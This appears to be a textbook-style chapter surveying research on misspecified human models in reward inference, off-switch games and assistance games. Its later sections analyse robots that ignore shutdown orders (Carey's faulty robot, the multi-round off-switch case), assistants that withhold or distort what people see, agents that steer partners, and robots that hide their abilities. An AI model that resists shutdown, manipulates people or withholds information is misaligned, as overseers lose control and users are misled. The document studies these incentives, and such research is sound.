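No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Their robot chooses the reward parameters that make the recorded human actions most likely. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence and the error in the inferred goal by the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*.

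The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of recordings and any limit on the model's error, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a person for whom the model stays within that limit in every state and for every goal. Yet from this person's recordings, the robot infers a goal whose squared distance from the true one is more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the mistake isn't due to unlucky data.

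A human model can lead to the wrong goal even when its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour is small. This can happen if the person has an unusually strong preference for tiny ranges of actions around the recorded ones, but only when they have the true goal. The ranges can be so narrow that they hardly affect the KL divergence, yet they contain all the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because someone would have to favour turning the wheel by exactly 10 degrees, for example, while having no special preference for 10.1.

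The encouraging result is an upper limit on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π*(· | s, θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s, θ*)) ]

Here π* is the person's real policy and π̃ is the model. The average on the left is over possible recordings, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the limit.

This theorem requires that a single set of parameters fits the person's recorded behaviour best under their real policy. It also requires both the real policy and the model to be strongly log-concave in θ, with a constant c above zero. Roughly, this means that as θ changes, the log-probability of each action can rise and then fall, but can't fall and then rise again. Hong and colleagues show that quite ordinary behaviour can break the second condition. On a small grid, moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

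They also derive limits on the model's error for particular biases. If a person is more short-sighted than the model assumes, the KL divergence is at most proportional to the difference between their discount factors. This limit can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it is 500, whereas the divergence between the Boltzmann robot's predictions for a tea drinker and a coffee drinker is only 0.46.

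The experiments were more reassuring than these numbers. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the robot's model of the person came with small errors in the goal it inferred. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to crash too early because they didn't allow enough for gravity. As the researchers moved the robot's model from near-perfect play towards a behaviour clone of the players, the robot's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

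The clone stood in for people in this test, and each intermediate model mixed near-perfect play with the clone's behaviour, which was the right answer. Designers who improve a model in practice don't know the right answer, and may correct one bias while leaving another that used to cancel it out.

### Which errors do no harm

An inferred reward function can be numerically close to the true one and still recommend the wrong actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider which policies a reward function ranks above others. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other:

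- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward

Let f be the robot's human model and g the way people really turn rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that the robot always learns a reward function with the right ranking if and only if

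g = f ∘ t

where t changes reward functions only in these three ways. In other words, a person with a given goal has to behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent goal.

A wrong value of β can pass this test. Someone with β = 2 behaves as a model with β = 1 predicts for a person whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling the rewards doesn't change the ranking. But if the robot has only a short list of goals with fixed rewards, it can't consider the doubled rewards, and a wrong β still makes it too confident or too cautious. The tea habit fails the test because a coffee lover who makes tea on 60% of mornings behaves as the Boltzmann model predicts for someone who mildly prefers tea.

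The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, unlimited data and a model that would yield the right ranking if it were correct. It also assumes that every policy people might follow is one the model could produce for some reward function. These policies depend only on the current state, so the theorem covers people who adapt to a robot only if the state includes what they have seen the robot do.

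This approach treats a slightly wrong ranking and a completely reversed one as equally bad. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove the effects of shaping and of moving reward between outcomes, scale both functions to the same size and compare them. A distance of 0 means that both give the same ranking. A human model is ε-robust to a kind of real behaviour if every reward function the robot could learn from that behaviour is within ε of the true one, and if further conditions like those in the 2022 paper hold. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for this robustness, and conclude that even very mild errors in the human model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

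This does not contradict Hong and colleagues, because they measure the error differently. Suppose a person should choose A over B 49.5% of the time, given their goal, but a slight bias raises this to 50.5%. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model infers that A is worth 0.02 more than B, when it is worth 0.02 less. The squared error in that difference is only 0.0016. Under the 2024 paper's distance measure, the error is 1, the largest possible, because the ranking has been reversed.

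Which measure is more useful depends on why the choices were so evenly balanced. If the person hardly cares, choosing the wrong option for them does little harm. But a beginner who presses buttons almost at random may care a great deal, and then the robot has inferred the opposite of a goal that matters to them. Behaviour doesn't distinguish these cases, because a low β and small rewards have the same effect on it.

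Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, when most real tasks don't have one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work use a better measure of distance.

### Literal and pragmatic robots with the wrong partner

A designer may not know whether people will try to teach the robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare two possible mismatches: a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person, who tries to teach it, and a pragmatic robot paired with a literal person, who acts as if working alone. They prove that the literal robot is more robust to a mismatch in any game where both players receive the same reward, and report that experiments with human data support this.

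The chain of best responses between these players explains why. Write J(person, robot) for the reward a pair expects:

J(literal, pragmatic) ≤ J(literal, literal) ≤ J(pedagogic, literal) ≤ J(pedagogic, pragmatic)

The literal robot plays the best response to a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person. The pedagogic person plays the best response to the literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal robot that wrongly assumes its partner is literal therefore does at least as well as it expected. The pragmatic robot plays the best response to the pedagogic person. Of the four pairings of person and robot, it gets the best result with a pedagogic person, as it assumes, and the worst with a literal one.

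Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. They don't test this with literal people, but their block game makes such a test easy. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and the low shape (two side blocks) has a starting probability of 0.2, against 0.8 for the tall one (a side block and a top block). The pedagogic person starts the low shape with a side block and the tall one with the top block, while the literal person is equally likely to start the tall shape with either block. The pairs then earn these average rewards, out of a possible 2.

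| Robot | With a literal person | With a pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right about control, since the finished shape depends on where the person puts their block only if the robot is pragmatic. But this control helps only people who know how the robot will interpret that block. Half the time, a literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side and gets the wrong shape.

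At these odds, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of all users are pedagogic. This threshold falls to 14% if the low shape has a starting probability of 0.3, and rises to 89% if it has one of 0.05. If the starting probability is above one third, the two robots make the same moves.

The pragmatic robot does better over repeated tasks if people adapt to it. Suppose a literal person gets the wrong shape once and from then on always starts the tall shape on top. They lose at most 2 points in total, however many shapes they build. With the literal robot, they would lose an average of 0.4 points per shape and could do nothing to prevent it. If the robot starts each task with the same belief, the pragmatic robot is ahead on average after five tasks. Milli and Dragan's result is therefore a good guide for a robot that people will use once or twice, but is less decisive for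 one they will use every day.

### When giving way looks like agreement

A robot that ignores adaptation can mistake compliance for preference. Suppose a person wants B and does B in the first round, while the robot does A. The person gives way and does A in the next five rounds. With the usual Boltzmann numbers, a robot with a state-only model counts one B and five A's, and its belief that the person wants A rises to 0.98.

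Now suppose the robot knows that half of all people give way after a disagreement like this, whatever their goal, and then keep doing A. The rest go on choosing by the Boltzmann formula. Five A's in a row have a probability of 0.60 if the person wants A and 0.50 if they want B, so they are only weak evidence that the person wants A. After the first B and these five A's, the robot's belief that the person wants A is 0.31.

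The state-only robot's mistake also reinforces itself. As the robot assigns a higher probability to the person wanting A, it does A more often, which gives the person more reason to go along with it. In Javdani and colleagues' shared-autonomy system, the robot didn't count its own movements as evidence of what the user wanted. But when a person goes along with the robot, they repeat its movements, and the robot counts that repetition as evidence.

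A robot could often mistake adaptation for preference. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-carrying experiment, 57% of the people who worked with the adaptive robot gave up the direction they had first preferred. A robot that learned preferences from their final choices would conclude that most of them had wanted its direction all along. People who were persuaded acted the same way as people who only wanted to finish, so the robot would need other evidence to tell them apart.

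The same problem arises with software. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In Dragan's talk, a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant that turns out to be full. The assistant persuades them to eat somewhere else without telling them this, and they give it a thumbs up. The approval is sincere, but a system that treats it simply as evidence of what the user wanted will learn that persuasion is a good way to handle a full restaurant.

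A robot that allows for compliance can learn almost nothing from people who agree with it. If it thinks that 90% of people give way, five A's raise the odds on A by only about 2%. Disagreement is still informative, because someone who keeps doing B while the robot does A hasn't given way. Each B therefore counts as much as it would if they were working alone.

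## How planning on a wrong human model affects actions and deference

A robot that knows exactly what a person wants can still choose badly if its human model wrongly predicts how the person will respond to its actions. The robot picks the action with the best predicted result, but that action may look best only because the model is too optimistic about it.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

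Suppose a self-driving car is choosing among ten ways to merge into a queue. Whichever it tries, the driver behind will make room 60% of the time. The car's predictions are correct on average, but each has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the car picks the merge with the highest prediction, that prediction will average about 75%, or about 85% with a hundred merges to choose from, although the driver will still make room only 60% of the time.

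*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. In its example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest favours options whose errors make them look better than they are. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

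If all the merges are equally good, choosing an overrated one does no harm, but overrating a merge can do harm when the car compares it with something more predictable, such as waiting. Suppose a merge earns 1 if the driver makes room and loses 2 if not, while waiting earns 0. With the true 60% chance that the driver makes room, merging is worth −0.2 on average, so the car should wait. But the car predicts a 75% chance, which makes merging seem worth 0.25, so it merges.

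Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what the decision-maker expected beforehand. If the car's planner accounted for the noise in its predictions and for drivers responding to all these merges in much the same way, it would lower its 75% estimate to nearly 60% and wait. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the objective, because estimating the chosen option's value accurately and choosing well are different problems.

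Such corrections are harder to apply to human models, because the designer has to know how large the errors are and where they occur. A behaviour clone tends to be least accurate in situations with few recordings, and a planner that searches widely will find the ones where the clone's errors make a plan look better than it is. Acting on such an error at least exposes it, which helps if the robot can withstand the first failure. An error that makes a good plan look bad can last indefinitely, as it did for Swamy and colleagues' black-box car, which never tried the merge that would have proved its model wrong.

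### The off-switch game

A robot can let the person decide instead of acting on its own prediction. Deference is its readiness to do this and to let the person correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a robot gains by deferring.

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

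Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The robot then never loses by waiting for the person's decision, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether U is positive or negative. Because the robot has the same goal as the person, it has no reason to prevent a shutdown that happens only when the action would do harm.

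The argument depends on the link between the person's choice and U. If the robot models the person as pressing the switch at random, waiting is never better than the best alternative.

Suppose the action is worth either 2 or −2, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, e = 0 | Wait, e = 0.1 | Wait, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
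| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With these symmetrical stakes, a robot that favours the action should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is 75% sure that the action is right, it should defer to anyone who errs less than 25% of the time. If it is 95% sure, the limit is 5%. A robot that is certain should expect no gain from waiting even if the person never errs, and a loss if the person sometimes does.

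Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a Boltzmann-rational person, who errs most often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is a choice that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choice follows the value. The second is the loss in value the corrections would cause if they were random.

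Their example of a person who shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has accurate information about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to notice a real fault. But the same calculation would lead a car to ignore a competent adult's attempt to switch it off if its human model underestimated that adult.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice without assuming the normal distribution or the Boltzmann formula, both of which it describes as unrealistic. Its analysis covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

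### Obeying orders

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given, whereas in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot learns what the person wants from a series of orders and may override any of them. The paper measures the robot's obedience by how often it follows orders, and its autonomy advantage by how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys.

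If the human model is right, the best robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it eventually obeys only the orders that are best. When the person makes more errors, the robot can gain more over blind obedience in the long run, but it learns the goal more slowly.

The effect of a wrong human model depends on the kind of error. Milli and colleagues compare the best robot, which averages over its beliefs, with a simpler one that uses the goal that makes the person's orders most likely. Misjudging how rational the person is can change the best robot's actions but never the simpler robot's, because the error only rescales the simpler robot's estimate of the rewards.

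Leaving out something the person cares about is more serious. Suppose a delivery robot's model of the person's goals includes only travel time and battery use, and the person orders a slow, hilly route at night to avoid waking the neighbours. That route is slower and uses more battery than the alternative, so no goal in the model would make it the best choice. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and takes the fast route.

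In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but still reached the full autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a check. The simpler robot should nearly always follow a person's first order, because a single order usually fits some goal. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

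All these results assume a state-only human, whose orders don't depend on whether the robot obeyed earlier ones. Someone whose robot keeps overriding them might start exaggerating or repeating their orders, and a robot that assumes a state-only human would misread those orders.

### A correction that can only look like a slip

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which the robot's reward function contains a programming error. In one game, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where the hidden goal θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error, so it values the risky route at 2 + 52θ.

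Once the robot has started on the risky route, the person can tell it to shut down, for a reward of 0. A faulty robot ignores the instruction because it calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 whatever θ is. If θ is 1, continuing actually gives −50. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, which is enough to make the person's expected reward negative whatever instructions they give.

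The error starts in the reward function and spreads to the human model, because the robot assumes that the person nearly always gives the instruction that the faulty function rates best. Under this model, nobody with either goal would want a shutdown, so the robot can only explain a shutdown instruction as a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse a block game in which a literal robot has a different flaw, but the person is equally powerless because no available move can correct the robot.

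Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown instruction gives an average reward of 0.9, which makes the game again worth playing. However, a robot that knows about this rule may avoid the places where the person can give the instruction. Carey considers compensating the robot for the reward it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding those places has some disadvantage for the robot, but fails if it has even a trivial benefit.

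He also shows how the check proposed by Milli and colleagues could fail. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the check, but then it always carries out the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot may ignore every shutdown order from then on.

### More rounds and costly questions

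The original off-switch game has only one round and no penalty for asking the person. Garber, Subramani and colleagues note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that later work has relaxed both assumptions, and that the main results hold only if human feedback carries no penalty.

With several rounds, switching off also ends the robot's chance to be useful later. Suppose there are ten rounds and two possible actions. Each action is equally likely to be one that earns 1 every round or one that loses 1 every round. The robot proposes one, and a rational person presses the off switch. The robot learns that this action is bad, but learns nothing about the other. If it stays on and proposes the second action, it expects to earn 4.5 over the remaining nine rounds, so it ignores the instruction to switch off, though it doesn't carry out the rejected action.

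A third button that means "wait" can solve this problem. A person who knows that the second action is good would press "wait", so pressing "off" now indicates that neither action is worth taking. This depends on people using the two buttons as intended, and someone who presses "off" whenever they are annoyed would mislead the robot.

People are also more likely to misjudge long plans. If someone misjudges each step 3% of the time, and one misjudged step makes their verdict wrong, they will misjudge about 26% of ten-step plans. At that error rate, a robot with a belief of 0.75 in the earlier table would stop deferring. It could ask about one step at a time instead, but each question takes up the person's time. With a belief of 0.95, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.1 to the robot, so it won't ask if the time a question takes is worth more than that.

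### Does a broad prior preserve deference?

Defenders of this approach reply that these failures happen because the robot is certain of a wrong model. A robot that assigned some probability to other reward functions, and to other ways people make mistakes, would treat an unexpected correction as a sign that its model was wrong. The results with extra features support this, and Carey's game is a harder test.

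Suppose the faulty robot gives the correct reward function a 10% probability and assumes that the person gives the wrong instruction 1% of the time. A shutdown instruction would be a mistake under every combination except the correct function with θ = 1. The instruction therefore raises the probability of that combination from 5% to 84%, and the robot shuts down. It would shut down as long as it had initially given the correct function a probability of at least about 1.1%.

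However, the robot must have that particular doubt. Carey argues that reasoning over every possible world and reward function is intractable, so designers will need approximations, which may also contain errors.

A broader set of human models can also make a robot less deferential, because doubt about the person can cancel out doubt about the goal. Suppose the same robot, with its 10% probability on the correct function, allows that the person may be giving instructions at random, asking for a shutdown half the time. If it gives this a probability above about 16%, it carries on when told to shut down, because the person's unreliability then explains the instruction well enough.

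A broad prior also narrows as evidence accumulates. After 20 mornings, the robot in the tea example assigned a 98% probability to a coffee lover preferring tea. If the person now asks for coffee and the robot treats the request as just another Boltzmann choice, that probability falls only to 95%. The person would have to ask five times in a row before the robot rated coffee as more likely. One request would be enough if the robot modelled explicit requests as far more reliable than habits. The robot therefore needs a good model of corrections as well as a broad prior over goals.

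Designers can't avoid the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the person and the robot see different things

A robot with a correct model of a perfectly rational person may still not defer to them if it knows something they don't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has written is of a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code gives a reward of 0, and running it gives the following rewards.

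| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This earns 1 overall. The best plan, which earns 1.75, is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The person still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but a refusal no longer blocks legacy code that would have worked.

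The assistant loses nothing by always deferring if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can tell them everything it has seen. When neither condition holds, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. One variant has three equally likely versions and two types of code.

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
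| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to always ask, and the pair earns 1 on average. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, and the pair earns 4/3. When asked, the person now refuses only on version 1.0, the only version where type B code does harm. If the assistant also asked about type A, the person would refuse that code on version 1.0 too, and the pair would lose the 1 it earns there. Letting the assistant send a limited number of messages can also reduce deference.

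These plans are optimal for a policy-responding human, who knows when the assistant will ask. Garber and colleagues find similar effects with a person who ignores the assistant's choices and decides only from what they see themselves. Differences in information are therefore enough to reduce deference, even when the person does not interpret a question as a signal. The plans maximise the payoff that the person and the assistant share, but Garber and colleagues caution that this payoff may leave out things the person cares about, and that avoiding shutdown to increase it could then be harmful.

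### Withholding information from the person

An assistant can also influence a person's decision by controlling what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines observation interference as an action that gives the person less information than another, otherwise equivalent action. The paper identifies three reasons why an assistant that shares the person's goal might still do this, each depending on a different assumption about the person.

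An assistant may interfere with what a person sees, even if the person plays optimally, when it has information that it can't pass on directly. Suppose someone asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software toolkit, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with their system. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that any choice from the list will work. Someone who knows this policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if one judges interference by the assistant's whole policy, as known to the person, instead of by each action separately, then some optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant always avoids it. But a person who doesn't know the policy may wrongly conclude that the hidden versions don't exist.

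The incentive disappears if the assistant can tell the person what it knows, or if it knows nothing that they don't. In another example, an assistant installs software on a machine that doesn't record errors. The installation fails half the time. Running an experiment gives the person a reward of 1 if the installation succeeded and -2 if it failed. The best assistant turns error recording back on, which raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5.

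The assistant has a different incentive, to mislead the person, when they pick whatever is best for them now without considering what the choice tells the assistant. Suppose they have to choose between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing, while the assistant needs to know whether they would prefer one built for graphics processing. It can learn this by making one of the two look like a graphics machine. A person who played optimally could signal their preference through their choice between the real machines, but the person and the assistant would need to have agreed on a code beforehand, which is unlikely. If the person can tell the assistant what they prefer, it has no reason to mislead them.

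With a Boltzmann-rational person, the assistant may withhold information even when neither of them knows anything the other doesn't. Suppose someone must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary shows which setting is better, while the full manual also shows by how much. With β = 1, a person who has read the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, they compare either 1 or 7 with 0 and get 3.86 on average, because they make many more mistakes when the difference is only 1.

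Emmons and colleagues explain that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the formula doesn't include the length of the text. The advantage depends entirely on assuming that people err more when less is at stake. If people made mistakes equally often whatever the stakes, both documents would give the same result. An assistant that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could therefore withhold useful details for no benefit.

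Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can prevent the person from choosing a product by hiding it. When the assistant saw two of the second numbers and the simulated person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, leaving the person only one.

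That policy would be a mistake with a more capable person. If the assistant hides four products, the pair earns about 1.21 on average, however the person chooses. With nothing hidden, a person choosing at random would earn 1.00, but one who always picked the product with the highest number they could see would earn 1.33. An assistant that wrongly believed this second person was choosing at random would take away their choice and leave them worse off. It would also never discover its error, because a person with only one option can't show that they choose well.

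## Whether modelling adaptation leads the robot to steer people

The assistant that hid four products out of five was acting on a wrong model of the person. An accurate model doesn't stop a robot from controlling what people do, because the incentive to do so comes from planning. The robot picks the action with the highest expected total reward. If its model of the person predicts that an action will change what they do later, the planner counts that change among the action's results, as it would a moved block.

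Suppose an action loses c units of reward now and has a probability p of moving the person to a way of working that earns g more in each of the n remaining rounds. The planner prefers that action to doing nothing whenever

p · g · n > c

This can happen without anyone programming the robot to influence people. The inequality is the same whether the action works by informing the person, blocking their way or wearing them down, and a better estimate of p makes the robot better at all three. Modelling adaptation gives a robot more ways to steer people than a state-only model does, because the robot can also plan to change what people expect and which habits they form.

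### Cars that change what other drivers do

Self-driving cars have traditionally predicted where other drivers will go and stayed out of their way. Dragan notes that such cars may never manage to merge on a highway and can get stuck at four-way stops. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead let the car plan on the driver's reaction:

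u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over the driver's possible paths u_H

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)), over the car's possible paths u_R

Here x is the current situation. In the first line, the driver treats the car's path as given and picks the reply that maximises their own reward R_H, which the researchers learned by inverse reinforcement learning. In the second line, the car picks the path that maximises its own reward R_R, given how the driver will reply. It carries out the first action and then plans again.

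The car merged in front of people to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without any programmed signals. In a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated people as obstacles.

The modelled driver responds to the car's whole path, including moves the car hasn't made yet, an assumption Tang and colleagues criticised. Frequent replanning corrects some of the resulting errors.

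Influence can also help the car learn about a driver. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car doesn't know a driver's style or attentiveness, so it inches forward at an intersection and watches how they react. This worked significantly better than observation alone.

The simulator result measures what the car gained, and a driver who braked for it may have lost time. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) still models the driver as choosing the best response to the car's actions, but adds the inconvenience to the driver to the costs the car minimises. Suppose merging now saves the car four seconds and delays the driver behind by six. A car that minimises only its own delay merges, while one that weights both delays equally waits. This limits what drivers lose, but only in the costs the designer included.

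Influence is easier to defend when the robot's goal matches the person's. In a handover task that Dragan describes, people took an object in whatever way was most comfortable at that moment, even if they would later have to twist an arm or change their grip to put it down. They still chose freely, but the robot predicted their choice and held the object so that the most comfortable grip was also a good one for putting it down.

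### Learning to steer from recordings

Designers can't always write down how people will react. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the cooking game Overcooked using only recordings of people playing together. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions from a fixed set of recordings, without further practice.

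The researchers recorded 20 games under the standard rules and five in which one player secretly earned a small bonus for moving ingredients to counters. They then changed the scoring so that a soup counted double in one kitchen if the human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes.

The agent learned to put a plate on the counter next to its partner, and in one game the partner then dropped an onion and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this, but some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down, and others had noticed a plate nearby and used it. The learning algorithm passes value backwards from a reward to the situations that lead to it, so a plate within the partner's reach became valuable, and so did putting one there.

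Ten people played with each of the trained agents. The offline-learning agent scored higher on average than both clones of the recorded players and an agent trained in simulation with a varied population of partners.

In further experiments, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. When the partner headed for the onions, the agent blocked their path, and when they turned to the tomatoes, it went back to its own work. Agents that used the partner's recent moves scored well above those that used only the current state. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same, which is good evidence that the gain came from changing what people did.

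Hong and colleagues also found that teams earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. That is weaker evidence of influence, because no soup is ready when a game starts.

All soups are worth the same under the standard rules, so a player following those rules has no reason to prefer tomatoes. The agent could not tell the player that tomato soup now earned double, so it blocked the onions. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could use the same skill to make people do worse. They give the example of recommender systems that waste people's time.

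### Failing on purpose

A robot can also influence people by letting them see it fail. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-clearing task, the robot reaches for a bottle that it knows is too heavy, so that the person will learn to empty it. The robot could have picked a safer action, but then the person would not have learned that it can't lift the bottle.

Whether a deliberate failure is worthwhile depends on how long the team will work together. In the earlier three-round example, trying both bottles every time earned more on average than doing nothing. Suppose instead that there are only two rounds. The person has a 0.9 chance of learning from the first failure, and the team earns 4 in the second round if the person has learned and nothing otherwise. Failing in the first round then gives an expected total of 3.6, while doing nothing earns 2 a round, or 4 in total. A robot that expects to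 work with the person for only two rounds should therefore hide its weakness.

The failure accurately shows that the robot can't lift the bottle. But the person doesn't know that the robot expected to fail, and may conclude that it is careless or badly built. Telling them that the bottle is too heavy could teach them the same thing without wasting a round, if they believed it.

### Robots that hide what they can do

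*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) examines when a robot should keep people ignorant of its abilities. The person and the robot share a reward that both know, but the person doesn't know which of two types the robot is: capable, or "confused", meaning able to do only part of the task. A transparent robot acts in ways that reveal its type. An opaque robot's actions leave the person with the same belief whichever type it is.

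In an example from Sagheb and colleagues, a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2. Finishing at 0 earns 1, finishing at 2 earns 2, and finishing anywhere else earns nothing. In each of five steps, the person can move the pair by 0.2 in either direction or stay still. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, and a confused one can only add 0.1 to the left. The pair starts at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. The researchers calculate that both types of robot should always go left, so the capable robot hides its ability and the pair earns 1.

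The result depends on how quickly the person learns, and in this example their belief changes gradually. Someone who could recognise a capable robot from its first move would do better with a transparent robot. They could start to the right, continue to 2 if the robot was capable, and still have time to turn back if it was confused. The average would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.2.

Sagheb and colleagues compared several kinds of simulated people in a similar game and in one with a robot arm. Their ideal Bayesian person knows the robot's policy, so one action reveals the robot's type whenever the two types would act differently. Their forgetful person reacts only to the robot's latest action and then returns to the original belief. For both kinds of people, hiding the robot's type was optimal from fewer starting positions in longer interactions. Among forgetful people, it was optimal more often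 with those who learned less from each action. Even with the Bayesian person, it was sometimes optimal when there were only a few steps, because the robot needed all of them for the task.

They then tested opaque and transparent robots with people.

| | Shared control of a simulated car | Building towers with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 30, online | 13, in person |
| Length of each interaction | 3 steps | 6 blocks |
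| Higher reward with | Opaque robot (p < 0.05) | Opaque robot (p < 0.001) |
| Difference in preference | Not significant (p = 0.29) | Not significant (p = 0.63) |

In the tower task, people identified the robot's type 48% of the time when it was opaque, which is no better than guessing, and 75% when it was transparent.

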